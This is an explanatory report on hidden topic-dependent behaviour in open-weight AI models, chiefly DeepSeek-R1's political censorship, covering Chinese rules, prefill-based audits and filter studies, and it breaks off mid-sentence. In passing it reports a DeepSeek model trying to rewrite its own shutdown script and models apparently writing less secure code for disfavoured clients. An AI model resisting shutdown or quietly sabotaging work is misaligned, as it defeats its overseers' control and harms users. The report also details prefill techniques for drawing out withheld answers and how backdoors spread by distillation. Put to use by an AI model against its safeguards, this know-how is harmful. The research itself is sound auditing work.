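# Hidden Topic-Dependent Behavior in Open-Weight AI Models on Politically Sensitive Subjects

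## What open-weight models are and how their behavior can depend on the topic

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to a given input. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and modify it. Some of these models change their behavior when a prompt involves certain political subjects. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, refuses many questions about the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square. By some accounts, it also writes less secure code when the code is for a group that the Chinese government disfavors. Researchers have also deliberately added political behavior to their own models to learn what doing so requires. Developers in any country can train a model to treat topics differently, but most documented cases involve Chinese models.

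Those models are widely used. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new derivative models there, which are made by further training, editing or compressing an existing model, were based on Chinese models. Nobody has a full count of actual use, because people who run models on their own machines don't report it.

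Few developers of open-weight models release their training data and code along with the weights, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as much as they like, but they usually cannot check what text it learned from or which answers its trainers rewarded.

### From training to answer

A language model starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next in the text. The model picks up facts, styles and opinions this way, and those repeated often in the text tend to influence it most. A model trained mostly on official accounts of an event will lean towards those accounts, even if nobody at the company considered the event.

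Post-training is the later training that teaches the model how to answer, including what to refuse. The developer supplies example answers or scores the model's own attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the same weights again. A model learns to refuse to discuss a massacre in the same way it learns to refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. The downloaded file contains billions of unlabeled numbers and no readable record of either refusal, so auditors have to work from the model's outputs or from patterns in its internal activity.

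Deployment adds more layers. Whoever deploys the model usually adds a system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before the user's message, such as to act as a bank's customer service assistant. Some models then write a reasoning trace, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. A user who runs the weights locally can read the full trace, but it doesn't reliably show what caused the answer.

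A company that hosts a model on its own servers can add a service filter, which is software that blocks prompts or answers. The filter is not part of the weights, so people who download them don't get it. A test on a non-political matter suggests that filters can make a large difference. The evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with its filters active, according to the trade site ChinaTechNews in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A finding about a hosted chatbot may therefore not hold for the downloadable model, or vice versa.

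### Measuring the effect of a topic

Topic-conditional behavior is a change in a model's behavior that depends on the subject or party named in the prompt and that the task does not call for. For example, a model might write a worse sorting program because the customer is in Taipei. Answers about Taiwan and Portugal should differ in content, so that difference does not count. The word, name or subject that sets off the change is called the trigger.

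To isolate the topic's effect, testers write matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the sensitive subject. They run many pairs, count how often a chosen outcome occurs for each version, and take the difference between the two counts.

Effect = rate of the outcome with the sensitive subject − rate of the outcome in the matched prompts without it

In a hypothetical example, a tester asks a model 100 questions about a banned protest movement and the same 100 questions about a comparable movement that no government bans. The model refuses 62 of the questions about the banned movement and 7 of the others, so the effect of the topic is 62% − 7% = 55 percentage points. The tester subtracts the 7% because the model refuses some questions about street violence regardless of the movement involved, and the 62% includes such refusals.

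These rates also vary by chance. For *n* prompts on each side and rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]. In the invented example, that is about 11 points, far too little to explain a gap of 55. Suppose the same tester requests 100 programs for each of two clients and finds security flaws in 24 for the sensitive client and 19 for the other (also invented numbers). The difference is 5 points and the margin is still about 11, so the data are consistent with no real difference. But a small study that finds no difference in code quality can't rule one out, and reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 2,000 programs per client.

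Matching questions is hard because swapping one massacre for another also changes how much the model has learned about the event and in which languages. A gap in knowledge can then be mistaken for censorship. Grading also introduces errors. Most refusals are easy to recognize, but deciding whether an answer is slanted or incomplete takes judgment. Testers with thousands of answers to grade often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and its grades may be slanted too.

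### Forms and origins

The behavior takes four forms. The most obvious is refusal, in which the model declines to answer or changes the subject. In a state-aligned answer, the model repeats a government's position as fact or leaves out what contradicts it. Omission is harder to notice because the answer seems neutral and complete but lacks something, such as a death toll, that the model would include for a comparable event. Omission overlaps with state alignment when everything missing would embarrass the same government. In the fourth form, the model does worse work on an unrelated task, such as writing code with more security holes because the prompt names a certain client or region.

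Any of these can have one of five origins, or several at once.

| Origin | How it produces the behavior | Does it travel with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Service filter | Software on the host's servers blocks the prompt or the answer | No |
| System prompt | The deployer's instructions tell the model how to treat the subject | No, though some publishers put a default prompt in a file beside the weights |
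| Post-training for law or policy | The developer trains the model to refuse, or to give approved answers | Yes |
| Composition of the training data | The text tilts one way or lacks certain facts | Yes |
| Planted backdoor | Somebody deliberately trains in behavior that appears only when a trigger is present | Yes |

Behavior encoded in a model's weights can also pass to models derived from it. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, is not guaranteed to remove the behavior. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can transfer it even when the new model shares none of the original's weights.

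Running the weights locally with an empty system prompt takes an afternoon and rules out a filter as the cause. Telling the other explanations apart is much harder. A company may train in a refusal to satisfy its regulator, or a saboteur may plant a backdoor. Both are stored in the weights and respond to a trigger, and they may produce the same text. They differ in who intended what and whether they disclosed it, but the weights contain no record of either.

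Topic-dependent behavior is hidden when the developer has not disclosed it and it is not apparent in ordinary use or standard tests. An open refusal to discuss Tiananmen is only weakly hidden, because anyone who asks will see it, even if the developer has published no list of forbidden subjects. Silently writing worse code for some clients is much better hidden. Each user sees one program and has no version written for another client to compare it with, and flaws are unlikely to raise suspicion because models write flawed code for everybody. An ordinary coding benchmark would also miss the behavior unless its tasks happened to name those clients.

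### What Chinese rules require of developers

For Chinese companies, "law or policy" includes the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 2 applies the measures to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 4 requires services and their users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same list includes terrorism, obscenity, ethnic hatred and "fake and harmful information".

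Providers must do more than block bad answers to meet these duties. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, report it and correct the problem through measures such as training the model further. Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

The pass marks missing from the Measures are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the company behind the Qwen models, helped draft it. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, eight of which come under the heading of violating socialist core values and closely follow Article 4.

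| What the assessor checks | Size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Content of answers to risky questions | Bank of at least 2,000 questions, at least 1,000 of them sampled | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500, at least 300 sampled | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | Bank of at least 500, at least 300 sampled | At most 5% refused |
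| Each source of training data | Random sample | At most 5% "illegal and unhealthy" information |
| Training data after filtering | At least 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software, for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The questions that a model should not refuse must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other things, so a developer cannot pass by having its model refuse everything about China. But an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure in the content test. A developer who has to satisfy both requirements has an obvious incentive to train in approved answers, although the standard does not order a model to recite official positions.

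The 90% mark applies to what the model puts out directly, before any other processing, which is how the State Administration for Market Regulation defines model-generated content. Screening users' inputs for keywords is a separate obligation. A developer whose model falls short therefore has to change the model itself rather than add a filter, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the changed model.

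The data rules make two of the origins in the table above harder to tell apart. If more than 5% of a sample from a website counts as illegal or unhealthy, the developer must drop the whole site, including its reporting on uncensored subjects. A gap in a Chinese model's knowledge may therefore result from the law even if no one trained the model to avoid the topic. The standard also calls for providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find.

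It is less clear how strictly companies must follow the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists it as "recommended", and the refusal percentages are in an appendix of reference methods. But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing and registration, which gives a company that wants to launch a public chatbot a good reason to meet it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated the standard and an earlier draft of a companion standard on data labeling. CSET notes that "safety" in the companion includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Its introduction to the main standard says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

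Neither the Measures nor the standard regulates the publication of weights. Both define a provider as someone who offers a service, through a chat window or a programming interface. As worded, neither would cover a laboratory that only uploaded weights and ran no service for the mainland public. But DeepSeek offers a hosted service as well as downloads, and a company that does both would have to do extra work to keep a politically unconstrained version for export. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release", while the well-developed rules concern services hosted in China. He adds that Beijing could stop the releases and evidently did not consider those of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

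China's export controls have since moved closer to covering model releases. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries on October 16, proposes adding 23 AI technologies, some of them related to large models, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. It excludes technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing and, from the day of publication, requires exporters of the listed technologies to register first. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, cite a ministry spokesperson as saying that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences. A week later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to *DeepSeek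 and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The same account said that the rules would ban the export of large models trained on China's "core data". The controls are based on what technology leaves the country, and the announcement sets no standard for what a published model may say about politics.

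## DeepSeek-R1: refusals and official answers stored in the weights

By January 27, 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and its new users were finding that it would not discuss some subjects. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, described a user asking R1 about the significance of Tiananmen Square. The app started to type an account of the massacre, then deleted it and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Questions about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, ended the same way.

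When text appears and then vanishes, a service filter has probably removed it, since a model cannot delete text it has already produced. But the deletions did not show whether R1 would also censor its answers when run without DeepSeek's software.

### Separating the app from the model

R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many for a laptop. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, which it made by distilling R1 into existing Qwen and Llama models. Meyer reports that the version with eight billion weights, running on a MacBook Pro, answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also gave information about President Xi Jinping, which the online R1 did not. It would not say whether Xi had done anything bad, but it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

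By contrast, the advocacy group Human Rights in China, in *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, relays the account of a user who ran DeepSeek locally and still got propaganda lines. The two reports need not conflict, because "running DeepSeek locally" could mean running any of seven models, only one of which was R1 itself.

Ian Webster, co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, ran a larger test of R1 without using DeepSeek's app. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster describes sending it 1,360 prompts, about 20 on each sensitive subject, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting the model. R1's canned nationalistic answers came without its usual reasoning trace, so Webster counted every answer without a trace as censored, which came to about 85% of them. That figure overstates the effect of politics because some prompts asked for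 help with things that other models also decline, such as getting around media restrictions. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gave 1,156 of these prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which refused about 83% of them.

Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, used the open weights to write the start of R1's reasoning themselves. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and someone who runs the weights controls all of that text, including the start of the model's reply. When asked about the Tiananmen protests, R1 had replied that it did not know how to approach the question. When Rager and Bau began its reasoning with the words "I know this," R1 described students and workers demanding reform, the declaration of martial law and casualties estimated in the thousands, using information already stored in its weights.

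Rager and Bau then tried a more leading opening, written as if the model were reminding itself not to discuss sensitive topics and to avoid "the following points". In English, R1 completed the list with the 1989 protests, Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans), Uyghur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. In Chinese, it listed misconduct by the government and the Communist Party. They cautioned that they did not yet understand how such lists related to the model's behavior. Because the opening implies that some topics are forbidden, the model will name some whether or not it refuses to discuss them.

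### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

A few months later, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, added the missing check. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler is a program that collects topics from the model and tests each one. "Prefilling" means writing the start of the model's answer for it. The crawler repeats five steps:

1. It picks a seed. The first seed is the phrase "a sensitive topic", and later ones come at random from the terms it has already found.
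2. It asks the model to explain the seed and starts the answer with a line such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues the list. With a reasoning model, this line goes at the start of the reasoning trace. The crawler keeps the first ten entries, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
3. It removes duplicates by translating Chinese terms into English and comparing their meanings numerically with those of earlier terms.
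4. It has the model write six requests for help with each new term, then gives the model those requests without any prefilled opening. If the model declines to write or answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused.
5. It adds the refused terms to the pool of seeds.

The fourth step checks the model's claims about itself against its answers. A topic the model made up to complete the list drops out if the model then answers questions about it. Finally, a language model groups the remaining terms into broader topics.

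Rager and colleagues measured how much the crawler finds by testing it on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose forbidden topics they already knew. Its developers have published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, though the results by category add up to 30, which fits the recall of 0.83 given in the text. Asking the model what it refuses to discuss did almost as well, finding 28 topics with fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic concerning harm, privacy and misinformation. Most of the topics they missed were kinds of request that do not look forbidden, such as asking for a recommendation.

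The crawler did much better than direct questions on a model the paper calls DeepSeek-R1-70B. Despite its name, this is one of the six distilled models, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Direct questions failed to bring out the topics that are sensitive for the Communist Party, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, on human rights, protests and censorship, and on China's political system. Meta's original model did not refuse these subjects in the same comparison, so the refusals probably came from DeepSeek's further training.

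The raw list includes topics that a tester might not have thought to try, such as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Other entries read like Chinese regulation. One covers anything that could damage China's national image and interests, which is close to the wording of Article 4 of the Interim Measures. The model could have learned that phrase from training for legal compliance or from the rules of many Chinese websites in its training text. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawler cannot identify where a refusal comes from.

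They also noticed that the model often ended its reasoning immediately, leaving an empty trace before the answer. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals from the crawl, the trace was empty in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the answers with an empty trace were refusals, which implies that the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the non-refusals. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that followed the Party's positions. Ian Webster's method of counting empty traces would have counted both the same way.

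Skipping the reasoning rarely causes a refusal. When Rager and colleagues forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, the model refused three of them, including one about types of tea. They also measured the gap between the model's raw scores for opening its answer with "Sorry" and with "Okay". The gap was 3.43 times as large with an empty trace, which they interpret as a causal influence towards refusal. However, the ratio is ambiguous because it would also exceed one if "Okay" scored higher in both conditions and its lead grew.

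### Ten thousand prompts in *R1dacted*

The crawl concerned a distilled model, but Naseh and colleagues tested R1 itself, and state that all their experiments used released open-weight models. They wanted prompts that R1 censors and other models answer. They derived 96 categories of sensitive people, events and issues from 1,965 articles in an archive kept by China Digital Times, a news organization that collects material deleted from the Chinese internet. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these categories, and the researchers extracted many more from large collections of Reddit and Twitter posts. They discarded every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept those it censored. About 10,030 English prompts remained.

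Outright refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship. The other 97.3% were state-aligned answers with no reasoning trace. For example, when the researchers asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 called the island "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and predicted reunification.

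Because the researchers kept only prompts that R1 had censored, the collection cannot show how often R1 censors. To measure this, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories, 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, the 1958–62 campaign that led to a catastrophic famine. With only 30 questions, the margin of error on that figure is about 17 points, so the ranking of categories is unreliable. The high overall rate is hard to dismiss, although these questions have no matched versions about other countries.

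Naseh and colleagues also ran the 10,030 prompts in other languages and on other models.

| Model | Language of the prompts | Share censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.34% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1 | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | English | 13 refusals, or 0.13% |

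DeepSeek-V3 is the company's general-purpose model, which contributed to R1's training. The researchers ran it on Microsoft's Azure service instead of DeepSeek's own servers, and it gave official answers 13.4% of the time. If pretraining text were the main cause of R1's official answers, V3 should give them much more often. The difference between the two models suggests that DeepSeek added most of the behavior in R1's later training. That difference is exaggerated, though, because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's failures, not V3's.

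The figures for distilled models are harder to reconcile with the crawl. The 70-billion-parameter version censored only 0.15% of the prompts in *R1dacted*, yet Rager and colleagues found that the same model refused requests on a range of Chinese political subjects. Language may explain much of this difference. Most of the terms the crawler collected were in Chinese, and it tested those with Chinese requests, while *R1dacted* gave the distilled models only English questions. The crawler also let the model write its own test requests. Neither team ran the other's prompts, so the language explanation remains a guess, but it would also account for the laptop model that discussed Tiananmen in English.

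R1 retains information about the subjects it censors. Naseh and colleagues started its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", a phrase R1 often uses on ordinary questions, and repeated the phrase when once was not enough. R1 then produced full reasoning and an answer for 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts. In 202 of the remaining cases, it reasoned at length but still ended with a refusal or a stock answer. Since R1 can describe events once this phrase is added, censorship of the training text cannot be the main reason it otherwise fails to discuss them.

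R1 showed no sign of censorship when asked to summarize or translate the 1,965 deleted articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. The trigger therefore seems to be a direct question about the subject rather than the mere presence of a name.

A last experiment tested how many examples are needed to pass such behavior on to another model. The researchers added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 distillation examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. With ten added examples, the model censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the researchers replaced the official answers with one fixed refusal, ten examples were enough to reach 98.5%. Scores on three mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at benchmarks would not have noticed the censorship. It also spread to other Chinese political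 subjects that the examples had not covered.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for material that R1 includes in its reasoning trace but drops from its answer, which is harder to spot than an official statement with no reasoning. They took 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and asked R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unconnected with China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and "Florida Man". They ran all the queries through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

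Only 12 topics produced no answer at all. Four of these returned an error reading "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned a blank. For every other topic, the reasoning trace contained at least one keyword from the prompt. Qiu and colleagues then calculated a relevance score:

Relevance score = 100 × (prompt keywords in the answer ÷ prompt keywords in the reasoning trace)

Of the 646 topics, 72 (11.1%) scored zero. For these, R1 reasoned about the subject and then answered without using any of its keywords. None of the 20 comparison topics scored zero. Topics about the legal system, politics and history had the highest rates of censorship, and specific events scored zero more often than general issues.

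The score can miss censorship. An answer that calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China passes because it mentions Taiwan. The 11.1% therefore can't be compared with the higher rates in *R1dacted*, where nearly all of the censorship took this form. Those rates came from the full R1, although Qiu and colleagues suggest they came from distilled models. The distilled models censored almost nothing.

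Stranger still, R1 reasoned about nearly all of the 646 topics, whereas its censored answers in *R1dacted* came with empty traces in both Chinese and English. Inviting R1 to comment may trigger less censorship than asking it a pointed question, and some of the 646 topics are mild. DeepSeek's hosted version may also have behaved differently from the published weights. Running the same Mandarin prompts on a private copy would show whether it did.

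To find words that R1 had left out of its answers, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's answer as the one R1 should have written. For 52 of the topics about specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. On general issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did, and the researchers note that both words are common in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is the weakest part of the audit, because V3 censors some subjects itself and any two models differ in vocabulary. The words most often missing from R1's answers included "dimension", "objective" and "core", which V3 may have copied from R1's notes on how to plan a balanced answer.

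### What the hosted services add

DeepSeek's programming interface puts the company's own software between the user and the model, as the "Content Exists Risk" errors show. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined that software directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. In March 2025, they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between their browser and each server to compare what the service sent with what appeared on the screen.

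| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where it blocked most often |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

An input filter stops the question before the model writes anything. An output filter reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. In DeepSeek's traffic, a completed answer is marked "stop" and a blocked one "content_filter". The output filter caused the vanishing text that users saw in January. The blocked words had already reached the user's computer, and in DeepSeek's case often nearly the whole answer had. Even "Who is the leader of China?" could set off the output filter, because a correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat could also block after a web search but before the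 answer began.

None of these filters comes with the weights, and the exact numbers do not apply to R1 because DeepSeek's chat service was running V3 with web search turned on. But Ablove and colleagues also recorded refusals that came from the models rather than the filters. DeepSeek's service gave one refusal beginning "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" 36 times. R1 uses the same sentence in *R1dacted*, with no DeepSeek filter involved.

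Input filters in four of the services blocked the same questions in all five runs. The model was less consistent, and questions it refused at least once were refused in about three of the five runs on average. People who have access only to a hosted service can therefore repeat a question as a quick first check of whether a filter or the model is refusing it. The check is not conclusive, because output filters were also inconsistent. Only 29 of the 349 questions they blocked were blocked in every run.

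Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B refused almost nothing when they ran it themselves but was much stricter on its official website. Testing only the website would have made the downloadable model look far more censored than it is. By contrast, someone who sees DeepSeek's app delete an answer from R1 may wrongly conclude that a private copy will be free of censorship.

### What is established, and what the tests would miss

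R1's official answers most likely originate in post-training. They persist in the released weights, so a service filter cannot explain them, and most cannot be due to missing knowledge because R1 gives the facts once its reasoning is under way. Legal compliance is a simpler explanation than a secret backdoor, because Chinese rules require companies to control these subjects and the behavior is obvious to anyone who asks about them. The outputs cannot show which stage of training was responsible or what instructions DeepSeek's staff had.

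These findings describe the January 2025 weights. DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, that May. Wiggers (2025), in *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, reported a pseudonymous developer's test suggesting that the update answered fewer contentious questions than the January version. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* found that techniques for drawing truthful answers out of censored models also work on R1-0528, which suggests that it still has the underlying knowledge.

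How often R1 censors in everyday use is unknown, since every study chose its prompts for their sensitivity. *R1dacted* and the 646-topic audit both drew their subjects from the China Digital Times archive, so neither would have revealed different treatment of a subject the archive doesn't cover, which might be a small foreign company or an obscure exile group.

The crawler's main advantage is that it needs no such list, but it depends on the model's ability to name what it avoids. Rager and colleagues note on the project's website that a model may systematically refuse a topic without being able to state that the topic is forbidden. The share of topics the crawler finds is known only for Tulu-3-8B, the one model with an answer key to check the results against.

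All of these methods also rely on fairly crude signs: a refusal, a stock statement, an empty trace or a missing keyword. Most of them would miss a fluent answer that left out a death toll. A developer could also defeat the check for empty traces by training a model to write plausible reasoning before each official answer. None of the studies included requests to write code for a named client, which later testers found R1 refusing when the client was Falun Gong. All of the methods would miss a change in behavior tied to a name that the model does not itself list as sensitive, unless a tester happened to include that name in a prompt.

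## Political answers compared across models from different countries

R1's answers could reflect something particular to Chinese developers, or a caution that all models show on contested politics. Testers can check which by giving the same questions to models from several countries. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four from China and five from the United States, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026).

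### Nine models and 145 questions

The questions come from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually. For each question, the model had to describe a person, event, law or organization. The subjects range from Tank Man, the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks in 1989, to China's law on charities. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, although they had fewer conversations with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

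Pan and Xu measured refusals, length and accuracy. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", or if the model returned nothing. This rule agreed with human and LLM graders more than 90% of the time. Length is the number of characters the user sees, excluding any reasoning trace. A "completely inaccurate" answer lacks the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, must say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The accuracy grades matched human judgments 83% of the time.

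The table shows results for questions in Chinese, based on the regression figures and charts in the supporting information for Pan and Xu's article. Ranges cover runs at different temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is.

| Model | Country | Refused | Average characters, all replies | Average characters, without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
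| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% | 172 | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% | 265–279 | 386–425 | 21.5–22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | 180–184 | 244–251 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% | 422 | 447 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 Uncensored | US | 2.8% | 319 | 328 | Not graded |
| GPT-4 | US | 1.6–2.4% | 377–387 | 382–390 | 10.0–10.7% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | 315 | 318 | Not graded |
| GPT-4o | US | 0–0.1% | 965–998 | 965–998 | 7.8–8.0% |
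| GPT-3.5 | US | 0% | 513–518 | 513–518 | 6.2–7.1% |

On average, with each model weighted equally, the Chinese models refused about 35% of the questions and the American models about 1%. BaiChuan refused questions about democracy movements most often, followed by ethnic minorities and then protests, and it seldom refused questions about historical events or Chinese leaders. The order was much the same for the other three Chinese models.

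The evidence on length is weaker. Pan and Xu report that, even excluding refusals, the Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average, but GPT-4o accounts for most of that difference. The American models average about 506 characters with GPT-4o and 387 without it, compared with 359 for the Chinese models, and one Chinese model, ChatGLM, wrote more than GPT-4.

Accuracy also varied among the Chinese models. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did much worse than the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM had lower error rates than GPT-4. BaiChuan's 8.3% error rate may understate how often its answers were wrong, because refusals evidently did not count as inaccurate answers. If the 8.3% is a share of all replies, including refusals, about one in five of the answers BaiChuan gave was completely wrong.

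Errors are also hard to interpret. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. Training that steers a model away from Liu could produce this answer, but so could a lack of training data about him, since models often invent details about people who rarely appear in their data. Pan and Xu accept that both are possible.

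The oddest refusal Pan and Xu report came outside their 145 questions, when DeepSeek would not give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may be the reason, but this is a guess, and it fits poorly with the Chinese models' general willingness to discuss Chinese leaders.

### Can the language of the question reveal the cause?

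To see whether censored Chinese training text could explain their results without any training to refuse, Pan and Xu compared two gaps:

Language gap = refusal rate for Chinese prompts − refusal rate for English prompts, in the same model

Developer gap = refusal rate of Chinese models − refusal rate of other models, in the same language

If Chinese training text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found that every model they tested in both languages did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between models from Chinese and non-Chinese developers, which was about 33 percentage points for Chinese prompts. They conclude that training text explains only part of the gap between developers.

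The Chinese and English prompts are not always equivalent, which weakens this comparison. For the famine of 1959–61, the Chinese prompt uses the official euphemism "three years of difficulty", while the English one uses "Great Chinese Famine". The Chinese prompts also use "June Fourth incident" where the English ones use "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", and "Internet commentators" where the English ones use "the 50 Cent Party", a mocking name for people paid to post pro-government comments. If blunter wording provokes more refusals, it raised the English refusal rate and made the gap between the languages look smaller than it is.

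Even perfectly matched translations would not identify the cause, because a model uses the same weights in every language. Both a refusal learned from Chinese examples and a slant absorbed from Chinese text can carry over into English, so a small gap between languages is compatible with either explanation. The gap between developers is just as ambiguous, because Chinese and American companies differ in the text they collect, how they filter it and how they train their models to answer, and the study contains no pair of models that differ in only one of these. Pan and Xu also sent their questions through programming interfaces, where a company's filters may have blocked some of them.

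Their other main test uses 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the law against domestic violence. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the developer gap shrank. This is good evidence against a general technical weakness or a commercial preference for terse answers, but poor evidence against gaps in the training text. Pan and Xu checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on each of the 30 subjects, so a Chinese model would have had plenty of training text on them. A model that refused only for lack of training text would therefore show the same pattern.

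ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, is based on a version released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This timing is a further hint that regulation may have led to more refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its origin in academic research might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say that their observational study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

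To separate the effects of training text and post-training, researchers need to change one while holding the other constant, or show that a model has learned information it withholds. The work on R1 comes closer to meeting both tests and suggests that post-training is the cause, but the same can't be assumed for BaiChuan or Ernie Bot.

### 2,371 political figures in six languages

Pan and Xu's 145 questions all concern China, so they could not show whether a Russian model avoids Russian subjects. Noels, Bied and colleagues covered a wider range of countries in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (April 2025). They analyzed 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name. The 2,371 figures came from around the world, and the 14 models and configurations came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. Each answered in whichever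 of the six official UN languages it supported.

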